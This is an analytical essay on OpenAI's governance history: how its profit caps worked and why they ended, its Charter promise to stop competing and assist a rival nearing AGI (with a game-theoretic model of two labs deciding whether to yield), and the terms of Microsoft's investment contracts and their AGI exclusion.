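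There is a reasonable case for some increase, because a fixed multiple is worth less the longer an investor waits for it. A sevenfold return works out to about 21% a year over ten years but only about 10% over twenty, which is low for such a risky investment. A rising cap also gives investors less reason to press for quick payouts. But 20% is a high rate, and OpenAI did not expect to have profits to share for years. Six increases would have tripled Microsoft's limit by 2030, possibly before OpenAI had distributed anything. Unless OpenAI's payouts grew extremely fast, the rising cap would have kept delaying the point at which the charity received everything above it, which was the purpose of the arrangement.

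### What employees held

OpenAI's staff held units rather than ordinary shares. The units entitled them to part of the company's future profits, and OpenAI said in 2019 that it capped these returns as well. The formula is harder to apply to employees because they contribute work, so there is no obvious *I* to multiply. *I* would have to be some value that OpenAI assigned to the units when it granted them. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* could not work out how employees' equity operated, and Not For Private Gain complained in November 2025 that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its caps.

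Since there were no profits to share, employees made money by selling their units to outside investors. OpenAI arranged one sale in 2021, which brought in the investment firms Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global, and a second in early 2023. A third was pending when the board removed Altman that November. The sale price depends on what buyers think the units will eventually pay, so employees could get rich from a rising valuation long before OpenAI made a profit. At a valuation of $29 billion, buyers had little reason to discount the units for a cap that investors and employees would reach only after earning $150 billion. Employees therefore had a financial interest in OpenAI's growth close to that of employees at any successful start-up.

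### Why OpenAI ended the caps

In December 2024, OpenAI justified its plan to reorganise by citing the rising cost of AI development, with large companies now investing hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors wanted to back the company but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In the announcement, OpenAI described the capped profit shares as part of the 2019 structure but did not say outright that the caps would end. In May 2025, Altman signalled that they would, writing that OpenAI was moving to a "normal capital structure". He explained that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

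Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, found this hard to follow. He argued in *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that if competition meant OpenAI would never make trillions, its investors would never reach the caps and had no reason to mind them. He took their reported objections as a sign that they saw a real chance of reaching the caps. He is largely right about early investors. Microsoft's stake after the change was worth about $135 billion, more than the $92 billion in Smith's memo or the $110 billion that figure would have become after one yearly rise. The argument is weaker for new investors. Someone buying at a $300 billion valuation with a cap of two or three times the investment might object to the cap without believing in AGI at all, because it would remove most of the reward for taking a large risk.

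Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago whom Lovely quotes, wrote that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain" OpenAI's ability to raise funds, so the real purpose of the reorganisation must be to escape the charity's mandate. A cap that high would not deter investors at a valuation of $300 billion, because OpenAI would have to distribute $30 trillion before an investor reached it. But by 2021 OpenAI was offering new investors much lower caps, so he was not addressing the terms they got.

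OpenAI's fundraising record is better evidence. OpenAI raised $13 billion from Microsoft despite the caps, and Kahn's sources called the share sale of early 2023 heavily oversubscribed, even though Microsoft was due to receive profits before the buyers. By 2025 investors were pushing harder for a reorganisation. Those in the two latest rounds had reportedly secured the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise by certain dates, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on the change. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds, but it blamed this on the nonprofit's governance. It is also not clear from the right to reclaim money which part of the old structure investors disliked.

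OpenAI later gave up the caps but let its nonprofit keep the power to appoint the new company's directors, and SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. Investors evidently accepted the nonprofit choosing the board, so the caps were probably a large part of what had bothered them.

That would justify offering better terms to new investors, but it does much less to explain why OpenAI removed the cap for existing ones, who had already invested and agreed to a limit. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, wrote that "until recently" every investor's cash flows had been capped, which implies that OpenAI had already found a way to treat new investors differently. The best practical reason for removing the cap for everyone is that Microsoft could block a reorganisation, and was unlikely to approve one that left it as the only large investor with a cap. This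 explains why OpenAI had to bargain with Microsoft, but not why the charity should have borne so much of the cost.

### What the charity gave up

In the October 2025 reorganisation, the charity exchanged its small direct stake and its claim on profits above the caps for 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant entitling it to additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the charity had been entitled to far more. He compared a possible market value of $1 trillion with Levine's estimate that the old caps totalled about $272 billion. On that view, the charity already owned nearly three-quarters of the company.

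Levine's estimate is close to the $242 billion in Fortune's documents, but Mowshowitz's comparison treats the caps as fixed. The table below shows what the charity would have received under the January 2023 terms with the caps at their original level and after they had grown tenfold, assuming all caps rose by 20% a year. The last column shows a plain 26% share. All the figures ignore the warrant and any investors who joined after January 2023.

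| Total profit OpenAI ever pays out | Original caps | Caps ten times higher | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $65 billion | $6 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $758 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $7.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The charity gets more from its new 26% stake than it would have under the original caps, as long as OpenAI pays out less than about $330 billion in total. If OpenAI makes $1 trillion, Mowshowitz is right that the charity lost hundreds of billions, provided the money arrives early. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the yearly rises in the caps would have left the charity almost nothing, and the 26% stake would be much better. In that case, OpenAI gave away most of the charity's claim when it agreed to the rises, more than two years before it abolished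 the caps.

At $10 trillion the charity loses heavily either way. OpenAI's 2019 promise to return almost everything to the world was about profits on this scale, and the warrant is the only part of the new terms aimed at them. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The Information cited a person involved in the talks as saying that it could bring the charity shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's value reached $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant's 15-year deadline gives the charity a reason to favour speed when the public might need caution. The old claim on profits above the caps also rewarded the charity for enormous success, but it had no expiry date.

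## The promise to stop competing and assist another project

The cap on returns was meant to share the money if OpenAI built AGI first. OpenAI had also planned for another project getting there first. In the Charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". People call this promise the stop-and-assist clause.

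OpenAI said it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" in the last stage of development. Suppose two labs are a few months from AGI. A lab that spends three months looking for dangerous flaws may lose to one that doesn't, so each is tempted to skip the work, even if both would prefer to do it. If one lab drops out, the other has time to look for them.

The promise could help before OpenAI acted on it, because a leading lab that expected OpenAI to stop competing would have less reason to hurry. But the lab would have to believe that OpenAI would give up the most valuable technology it had ever worked on. OpenAI's withdrawal would also remove only one competitor. If a third lab were close behind, the leader would still have to hurry, though OpenAI's researchers and computers might lengthen its lead.

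### What OpenAI would have to decide

OpenAI did not specify in the Charter who would decide whether another project met the conditions. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board would have made the final decision. The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI itself had reached AGI. The directors would have depended on OpenAI's executives and researchers for nearly all the technical evidence.

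OpenAI also left "value-aligned" undefined. The natural reading is that the other project would have to share the Charter's aims, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and not concentrating power. The directors could have looked at who owned the project, what it had promised and how it had behaved, and a strict board could have ruled out almost every rival on these grounds. In 2018 the leading lab, and so the most likely to come close to building AGI, was DeepMind, which Google had acquired. Altman had first proposed OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build AGI first.

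"Safety-conscious" is a little easier to judge, since labs publish safety research and outsiders can see how cautiously they release products. But the most important evidence is private, including how a lab tests its unreleased models, what it does when a test goes badly, and whether its safety staff can delay a launch. OpenAI would have needed the rival's cooperation to see it, when both companies had a great deal to keep secret.

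OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger for deciding that a project "comes close" to building AGI might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This was only an illustration, and OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so the promise was less exact than the number makes it sound. There is no accepted method for estimating such a chance, and well-informed people who look at the same models disagree widely. "Success" is also vague, because a project could be likely to build AGI but unlikely to make it safe.

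The words "before we do" make the promise also depend on OpenAI's own progress. If OpenAI and a rival were both a year from AGI, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to stop competing because the rival was not ahead. Yet OpenAI had said it feared this kind of close race.

Staff and investors had all signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial stake, so OpenAI's paperwork would have favoured the board if they had objected. In March 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". This offer was broader than the Charter's commitment to stop competing and assist, because the other organisation did not have to be close to AGI. It was also weaker, because OpenAI said only that it was "willing" to merge.

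The signatures could not guarantee that the help would be useful. Assisting another lab mostly means lending it researchers, computers and unpublished knowledge, and the researchers could have left for a third company instead. Keeping the promise also became more expensive as OpenAI grew. In 2019, when OpenAI was valued at $1 billion, a merger without payouts would have disappointed a small group of backers and about 100 employees. It would have wiped out fortunes by October 2025, when the valuation had reached $500 billion.

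### Two companies that each think they are safer

Suppose two companies, A and B, have both made OpenAI's promise, with the two-year trigger. Each has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Each knows about its own unreleased models but sees only the other's released products, which are some months out of date, so each puts the other's chance at 40%. Neither company stops competing, because neither thinks its rival's chance has passed 50%.

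B could tell A how much progress it has made, but A would have reason to suspect exaggeration because B would gain a great deal if A stopped. To settle the matter, the companies would have to let each other, or an inspector they both trusted, look at their most secret work.

Suppose they do this and find that they are level. Read strictly, the promise doesn't apply, since neither is ahead. But suppose they want to honour its purpose anyway, and one of them has to give way. Each company thinks the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if it built AGI without a competitor, and 20% if the other company did so. They agree that racing would add 10 percentage points to the risk, whoever won, because the winner would have skipped safety work. Each thinks it would have a 50% chance of winning a race.

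| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe, in A's view | Risk of catastrophe, in B's view |
|---|---|---|
| B gives way and A builds AGI | 10% | 20% |
| A gives way and B builds AGI | 20% | 10% |
| Both race | 25% | 25% |

The last row is the average of 20% (if the company that rates itself safer wins) and 30% (if the other wins). Both companies think racing is the worst outcome, but each would much prefer the other to give way, so each has a reason to wait.

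If A believes that B will yield with probability *q*, A expects a risk of 10% × *q* + 25% × (1 − *q*) from holding out. When *q* is above one third, this is lower than the 20% risk it expects from yielding. B can make the same calculation, so if each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will yield, both hold out and they race. Knowing that the other company has promised to yield makes a race more likely, because it is a reason to estimate a higher *q*.

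Yielding works better when one company is clearly behind. If A expects to win only 10% of the time, its estimate of the risk from racing rises to 29%. A also has little reason to expect B to give up a winning position, so A should yield, even though it believes B is twice as dangerous. However, a company so far behind was probably putting less pressure on the leader, so its withdrawal may help less than the example assumes.

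The same reasoning gives a general rule for a company that doesn't expect its rival to yield. Let *w* be its chance of winning, *g* the extra risk it sees in its rival, and *d* the extra risk from racing. Yielding means accepting *g* for certain. Racing means accepting *d* for certain and *g* only if the rival wins, which has a probability of 1 − *w*. Yielding is therefore safer when

*d* > *w* × *g*

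In the example, *d* is 10 points and *w* × *g* is 5, so yielding is safer. But if A thought that B's AGI would carry a 40% risk, *g* would be 30 points and *w* × *g* would be 15, and A would race. A company can therefore sincerely accept the argument for yielding and still never find a rival it trusts enough. Its staff probably chose to work there partly because they think it is safer than the others, which raises *g*.

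### What the promise was worth in law

The stop-and-assist clause was a published principle, not a contract with any other lab. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the operating agreement of the for-profit subsidiary, which ranked the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. This protected a board that wanted to honour the promise, but neither a rival nor a member of the public could have sued to make OpenAI keep it. An attorney general could have argued that the directors were betraying the charity's purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, by continuing to race. The directors could have replied that OpenAI would best serve that purpose by building AGI itself.

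Microsoft may also have been able to block a merger, the most complete form of assistance. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, made a "merge and assist" clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation based partly on his notes. The promise was already in the Charter, so he was presumably trying to protect it from the deal. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

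Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so his notes are not neutral evidence. If the notes are accurate, Microsoft gained the power to refuse a merger about four months after OpenAI had publicly offered to merge even if investors got nothing. OpenAI could still have stopped competing without a merger, but it would have been harder to let another lab use its people and technology.

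Competition law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But it expected to work out the specifics in agreements with the other project, and a promise by one leading AI company to another to stop competing looks much more like what the Act forbids. A safety motive might not make such a deal lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defence from a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. Regulators would review a full merger separately and could try to block it for reducing competition.

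By September 2026, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a government exemption from antitrust law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. If OpenAI signed an agreement to stand aside for a rival, plaintiffs like these would have much stronger evidence than public remarks.

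### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI's board discussed a merger with a rival in the days after it dismissed Altman. The Information reported that month that the board had approached Amodei about combining OpenAI with Anthropic, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. The idea did not get far.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who removed Altman, described the talks in a deposition that became public about two years later. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports his testimony that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about a merger. He said the talks collapsed over "practical obstacles", which Marketing AI Institute thinks probably involved the two companies' complicated agreements with their investors. Sutskever also testified that other directors had been a lot more supportive, and said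 Helen Toner had suggested the merger. Toner publicly disputed this after the deposition came out. Who started the talks is unclear, but according to both the 2023 report and Sutskever's testimony, they took place and soon failed.

The board was probably looking for a chief executive more than it was acting on the Charter. It approached at least three other people about the job, including a former head of the software site GitHub and a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and none of them ran a lab that was trying to build AGI. Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI would have helped a project that was about to overtake it. But OpenAI, with ChatGPT and GPT-4, was ahead of Anthropic when it considered a merger that would have put the smaller company's chief executive in charge.

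Anthropic was still the most natural partner for OpenAI under the Charter. Amodei and others had left OpenAI to found it because they thought OpenAI was commercialising its technology too quickly. But the two companies went on to compete fiercely. The generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without their rivalry, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026).

The failed talks are weak evidence about whether a planned merger could work, because the directors had only a few days and most of the staff were threatening to leave. With the two years' warning in OpenAI's example, the companies would have much longer to deal with investors and regulators, but also longer to change their minds.

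### Has OpenAI already met its own trigger?

Altman's forecasts support an argument that OpenAI should already be preparing to stand aside. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term". The term ends in January 2029, and "probably" means a better-than-even chance. From January 2027 its end will be less than two years away, so anyone who still holds that forecast will think that some project is within the range OpenAI gave as its example.

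On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on the company's GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Tech Trenches, which cites a report by Axios.

The main objection is that OpenAI promised to yield to another project, and Altman did not predict that another project would win. He had also said that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", so he may well have expected OpenAI to get there first. To apply the clause, OpenAI would have to believe that a particular rival was close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI, and worthy of its trust, and Altman's forecast included none of these conditions.

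The whole field can also pass the 50% mark much more easily than any one lab can. If three labs each have an independent 25% chance of building AGI within two years, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will. AGI would then probably arrive in that time, but no lab would be close to the 50% that triggers the promise. This situation can last longer when the labs are more evenly matched, which is also when they are under the most pressure to cut corners.

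These objections show that OpenAI has not clearly broken its promise, but they do less to defend its silence about how it would recognise when to keep it. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to disclose any information about how it would put the commitment into practice. Brockman made the answer harder to guess the following September, when reporters asked him about AGI and he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". People can at least try to measure AGI as the Charter defines it, but if AGI is a spiritual concept, nobody can estimate a rival's chance of reaching it within two years.

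### The principles of April 2026

OpenAI published a new statement of its principles on 26 April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not repeat the promise to stop competing and assist another project. His closest statement was that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

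This improves on the 2018 promise in one way. It avoids the standoff between A and B, because labs could pause together even if they were level, without anyone having to decide which was safest. But Altman said only that he expected such periods, and OpenAI would resume work afterwards. He also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles changed, but he did not explain why he had left out the Charter's best-known promise.

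*Their principles*, a critical blog post comparing the Charter with the new statement, declares the promise "gone". It counts twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new statement. But the Charter remained on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI did not announce its withdrawal. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that "five core principles" guided its work, and listed Altman's five. OpenAI therefore had two public accounts of its principles, and only the Charter included the promise.

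OpenAI is not free to take the Charter down. As a condition of the 2025 recapitalization, it agreed with the California Attorney General that OpenAI Group, the new public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain regards the agreement to publish it as a renewed commitment to stop competing and assist another project, but points out that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

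California's wording supports two readings. OpenAI could say that it only has to keep the page online. The attorney general could answer that the company also agreed that the Charter describes the principles it "will use", and that it cannot replace them with five others while leaving the old text online. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before a change in the company's mission, but that rule does not mention changes to the Charter.

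The 2025 conditions also leave it unclear how the company's directors should decide whether to stop competing and help a rival. On safety and security issues they may consider only the mission, and OpenAI's Charter puts the stop-and-assist clause under the heading "Long-term safety". That is a good argument for ignoring shareholders' losses in this decision. If the decision counted as a safety or security matter, the charity's safety committee would also have an effective right to approve it. But California's agreement does not mention helping a rival, and it describes the committee's oversight in terms of how OpenAI develops and releases models. If a safer competitor pulled ahead, the directors would first have to agree on whether stopping was a safety decision or a business one.

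## What Microsoft's contracts gave away and held back

Microsoft and OpenAI made three deals between 2019 and 2023, worth $13 billion in all. The first gave Microsoft the power to block an OpenAI merger. Each deal consisted of two contracts, one setting out Microsoft's rights as an investor in the for-profit subsidiary and the other governing how the companies would develop and sell the technology. The fullest official account is *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), in which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. The regulator removed commercially sensitive details before publishing it, so some terms remain secret.

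### Three deals in four years

OpenAI presented the first deal, in July 2019, as a way to avoid becoming a product company. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the obvious way to pay for computing power was "to build a product, but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for selling them. OpenAI would also use Microsoft's Azure as its exclusive cloud provider.

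SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that OpenAI would spend most of the $1 billion on computing power, and that Microsoft would eventually be its only supplier. Much of the investment would therefore return to Microsoft as revenue. For example, if OpenAI spent $800 million on Azure and the service cost Microsoft $500 million to provide, Microsoft would have spent a net $700 million on a stake priced at $1 billion.

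The sums in the table below come from GeekWire and the other terms from the Competition and Markets Authority.

| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment | $1 billion, with an option to invest another billion | Up to $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Who could sell the technology | Microsoft | Microsoft, and OpenAI to an undisclosed extent | Both, with restrictions |
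| Microsoft's right to appoint a director of the charity | Yes, but it never used it | Yes, but it never used it | No |

The 2019 contract made Microsoft solely responsible for selling new technology from the partnership, though OpenAI had publicly called Microsoft its "preferred" partner. By 2023 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI kept identical rights, so the licence excluded everyone but the two companies.

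While OpenAI was negotiating its second deal with Microsoft in February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies did not disclose the deal until January 2023, so for 22 months the public did not know that OpenAI had gone back to Microsoft for up to twice as much money as before.

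Microsoft got OpenAI's know-how as well as the licence, and the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's report on the 2026 trial testimony of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The number was due to grow to one Microsoft employee for every ten at OpenAI, which would have meant 77 people at OpenAI's size in November 2023. Microsoft would also earn money from OpenAI's payments for Azure, from a share of profits and from its investment. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship by the time of the trial, Quartz reported. Some of that revenue paid for running the computers.

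### No seat on the board, but a veto

Wetter also testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" and no role on OpenAI's board. The Competition and Markets Authority found that after January 2023 Microsoft could not appoint a director at any level of the structure, and that its voting rights as an investor were only of the kind that usually protect investors' money. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

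For three and a half years, until early 2023, Microsoft had the right to appoint a director of the charity, an exception to the rule that only the existing directors could fill a seat. One director among eight or nine could not have controlled the board, but would have seen its papers and heard its arguments. Altman was correct when he told the Senate in May 2023 that Microsoft had no board seat, though it could have asked for one four months earlier.

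Microsoft also had a say in what an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 called "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, mergers and dissolution. Each needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total. The others had contributed about $176 million between them, so they could not approve a decision that Microsoft opposed, which GeekWire describes as an effective veto. Microsoft could not impose a merger or a new structure, because OpenAI's side also had to agree.

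The memo came from OpenAI's own files and supports Dario Amodei's account that he discovered the merger veto that same month. According to the New Yorker, which Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length, Altman denied the provision existed, and Amodei then read it aloud to him.

OpenAI's directors could delay a release, cancel a research project or dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, since none of these was among the major decisions described in the court filings. They did need Microsoft's consent to merge with a safer company, or to wind OpenAI up if they concluded that it was doing more harm than good.

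### The AGI exclusion

Microsoft's rights also excluded AGI, a limit that OpenAI advertised as a safeguard. OpenAI wrote on a page about its structure that its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology" (quoted in Fanatical Futurist, 2023). It also wrote there that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" (quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*).

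The exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license was meant to keep the most powerful technology away from a company whose managers worked for shareholders. If OpenAI built AGI, its nonprofit board would decide who could use it and on what terms. Microsoft would have no right to put it into Windows or sell access to whoever paid the most.

The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 about giving up rights to AGI, because people in the industry regarded it as a fantasy. The executives did not expect AGI to exist before the contracts ended. A company will readily agree to a term when it expects to lose nothing by it, but it has a strong reason to renegotiate once the term starts to matter.

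The exclusion would have achieved little if Microsoft could have used OpenAI's know-how to build AGI itself. The contracts therefore barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and limited how much computing power it could use to train a model, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). This kept one of the world's richest technology companies from competing independently to build AGI, which may have done more for safety than the exclusion did.

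The exclusion did not stop OpenAI from building or selling AGI, and it did not cover dangerous systems that fell short of AGI. A model that was very good at designing viruses but poor at most other tasks would have been "pre-AGI technology", so Microsoft could have received a licence to it.

### What a declaration would have done

If OpenAI's researchers had told the board in the autumn of 2023 that a new model met the definition of AGI, the directors would have voted on it, presumably by simple majority, with no need for outside confirmation. If they had agreed, the model would have fallen outside Microsoft's licence. Microsoft could not have added it to its products or claimed a share of its sales under the commercial contract.

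After an AGI declaration, Microsoft would probably have kept its licence to GPT-4 and other earlier models until 2030. OpenAI wrote that AGI "is excluded" but that the terms still applied to technology from before AGI. That wording fits this reading better than accounts suggesting a bigger loss, such as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, which describes a declaration as ending Microsoft's access altogether. Microsoft would apparently also have kept its stake in the for-profit subsidiary, and with it a claim on profits up to its cap.

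If the board had declared AGI in 2023, OpenAI would still have been losing money and would have owed its investors up to $242 billion from any future profits. The columnist Matt Levine imagined that year that the board could hand investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to work for humanity, but OpenAI would have needed the money to do so.

The new model would also have been in Microsoft's data centres. Under the 2023 contract, OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure and pay to use a series of supercomputers that Microsoft was building for it. Even if those terms no longer applied to AGI, OpenAI would have needed somewhere else to run it. AGI is most useful when many copies are working at once, so OpenAI would have wanted more computing power than ever just after cutting off Microsoft, which supplied it.

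Microsoft would still have been bound by its contracts, so it could not simply have switched the machines off. But it could have refused to provide more than they required, declined to invest again, and argued in court that the model did not meet the definition. OpenAI could have found another investor more easily than another supplier. Even with a new investor, it would still have been bound by its promise to use Azure for everything else it did.

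These costs gave the directors a reason to delay a declaration even if they thought a system qualified. OpenAI's managers, however, had a reason to threaten one to get better terms. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and observers saw the power to declare it as leverage for changing the partnership. In either case, commercial considerations could have influenced a judgement that was supposed to be about the technology's capabilities.

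### A definition worth $100 billion

The arrangement depended on what counted as AGI. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit at the trial. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which matches the one in OpenAI's Charter almost word for word.

The companies appear to have added a financial test for AGI later. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors about its 2023 agreement with Microsoft. According to the documents, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the report from a TechCrunch summary. The $100 billion figure is close to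 the sum of Microsoft's projected return of $92 billion and the $13.3 billion that five of the first investors could have received.

The test was whether systems had "the ability" to generate the profits, so OpenAI did not need to have earned them. The board could have relied on a forecast, and Microsoft could have disputed it. Still, profit and capability can come apart:

- A company might make $100 billion from advertising in a popular chatbot that could not do most people's jobs.
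- A system might do most jobs better than people but earn little, because rivals with similar systems had driven down the price.
- A system might be so dangerous that a responsible company would never sell it. The board would have the best reason to keep such a system from Microsoft, and the most trouble showing that it could make money.

The test may also have become harder to meet. If the definition followed the 20% yearly rises in Microsoft's cap, its $100 billion threshold would have passed $200 billion after four rises, without any change in what the technology could do.

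If the report is accurate, the board had already lost much of its freedom to decide by May 2023, when Altman told senators that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. The board could still have declared a system AGI under the Charter's definition, but to remove that system from Microsoft's licence, it would also have needed to show that the system could make investors an enormous amount of money. The full 2023 contract is not public, so it is unclear how the two definitions fitted together.

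### "Below them, above them and around them"

In 2023 Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was "not hands off" and that "we are below them, above them and around them." Musk's lawyer quoted this at the trial as evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, and about whether customers could rely on it if OpenAI fell apart. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). He also testified that the agreements gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*).

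His explanation is plausible, since Microsoft's computers were "below" OpenAI's models and its products were built on top of them. But it also suggests that the board's power was limited. If Microsoft could carry on with the technology after OpenAI collapsed, the directors could not take existing models out of use by closing OpenAI down. They could stop OpenAI from building its next model, but Microsoft would have kept its licence to the last one and was ready to hire the people who had made it.

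The Competition and Markets Authority had to decide how much influence Microsoft had over OpenAI in practice. British law distinguishes "material influence" over a company's policy, such as being able to block some proposals, from de facto control, which is the ability to determine that policy. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019. OpenAI at first told the regulator that Microsoft had no material influence. In September 2024 it changed its account and described Microsoft's hold over five "critical inputs" to its business, which are not named in the published decision. OpenAI had earlier had a reason to play down its dependence, but by then it was trying to loosen the partnership and had a reason to stress it.

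The regulator read the companies' internal documents and found that Microsoft could use its control of computing to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI. That control had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems not to have objected.

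Microsoft also had influence outside its contracts. In January 2023 Altman texted Nadella about charging for ChatGPT and asked, "any preference on when we do it?" Nadella answered that sooner was best. OpenAI launched the paid version on 1 February. It had planned to charge anyway, partly because it could not keep up with demand, so the exchange is better evidence that Altman consulted Nadella than that Nadella made the decision.

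In March 2025 the regulator concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, but did not control it. The regulator gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, including Microsoft's agreement in January 2025 to let OpenAI get more computing power elsewhere. OpenAI had also raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from a group of investors that included Microsoft. The board had none of these alternatives in November 2023, so the regulator's conclusion may not hold for that time. However, the board dismissed Altman that month without consulting Microsoft and gave it less than an hour's notice, which would be hard to explain if Microsoft had been in charge.

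OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft probably restricted some of the board's decisions much more than others. Stopping the training of a dangerous model did not require Microsoft's computers and would have reduced spending on them. The board was in a much weaker position if it wanted to refuse Microsoft something important while keeping OpenAI at the cutting edge, because that required billions more dollars and ever more machines. As long as the directors accepted the Charter's strategy of staying at the cutting edge, they had to keep Microsoft reasonably happy.

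### How the exclusion ended

Microsoft's veto over changes to OpenAI's structure gave it a chance to renegotiate the exclusion. The companies announced new terms along with the reorganisation on 28 October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" (OpenAI, 2025).

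A panel might have been a good idea on its own, because independent experts would have had less to gain or lose from the answer than OpenAI or Microsoft, and could have made it harder to use a declaration as a bargaining tactic. But the companies did not say who would choose the experts, and Transformer noted that it was unclear what definition the panel would use. The panel's verdict also mattered less for safety than the board's would have, since Microsoft would keep its access to the models whatever the panel decided.

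Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, a limit on computing power would still apply, but the limit was far above the amount used to train the leading models. Within ten days Microsoft had announced a "superintelligence" team, becoming another company trying to build AGI. The team was led by Mustafa Suleyman, the Inflection AI co-founder who had joined Microsoft in 2024. OpenAI gained more freedom to choose its suppliers, but committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

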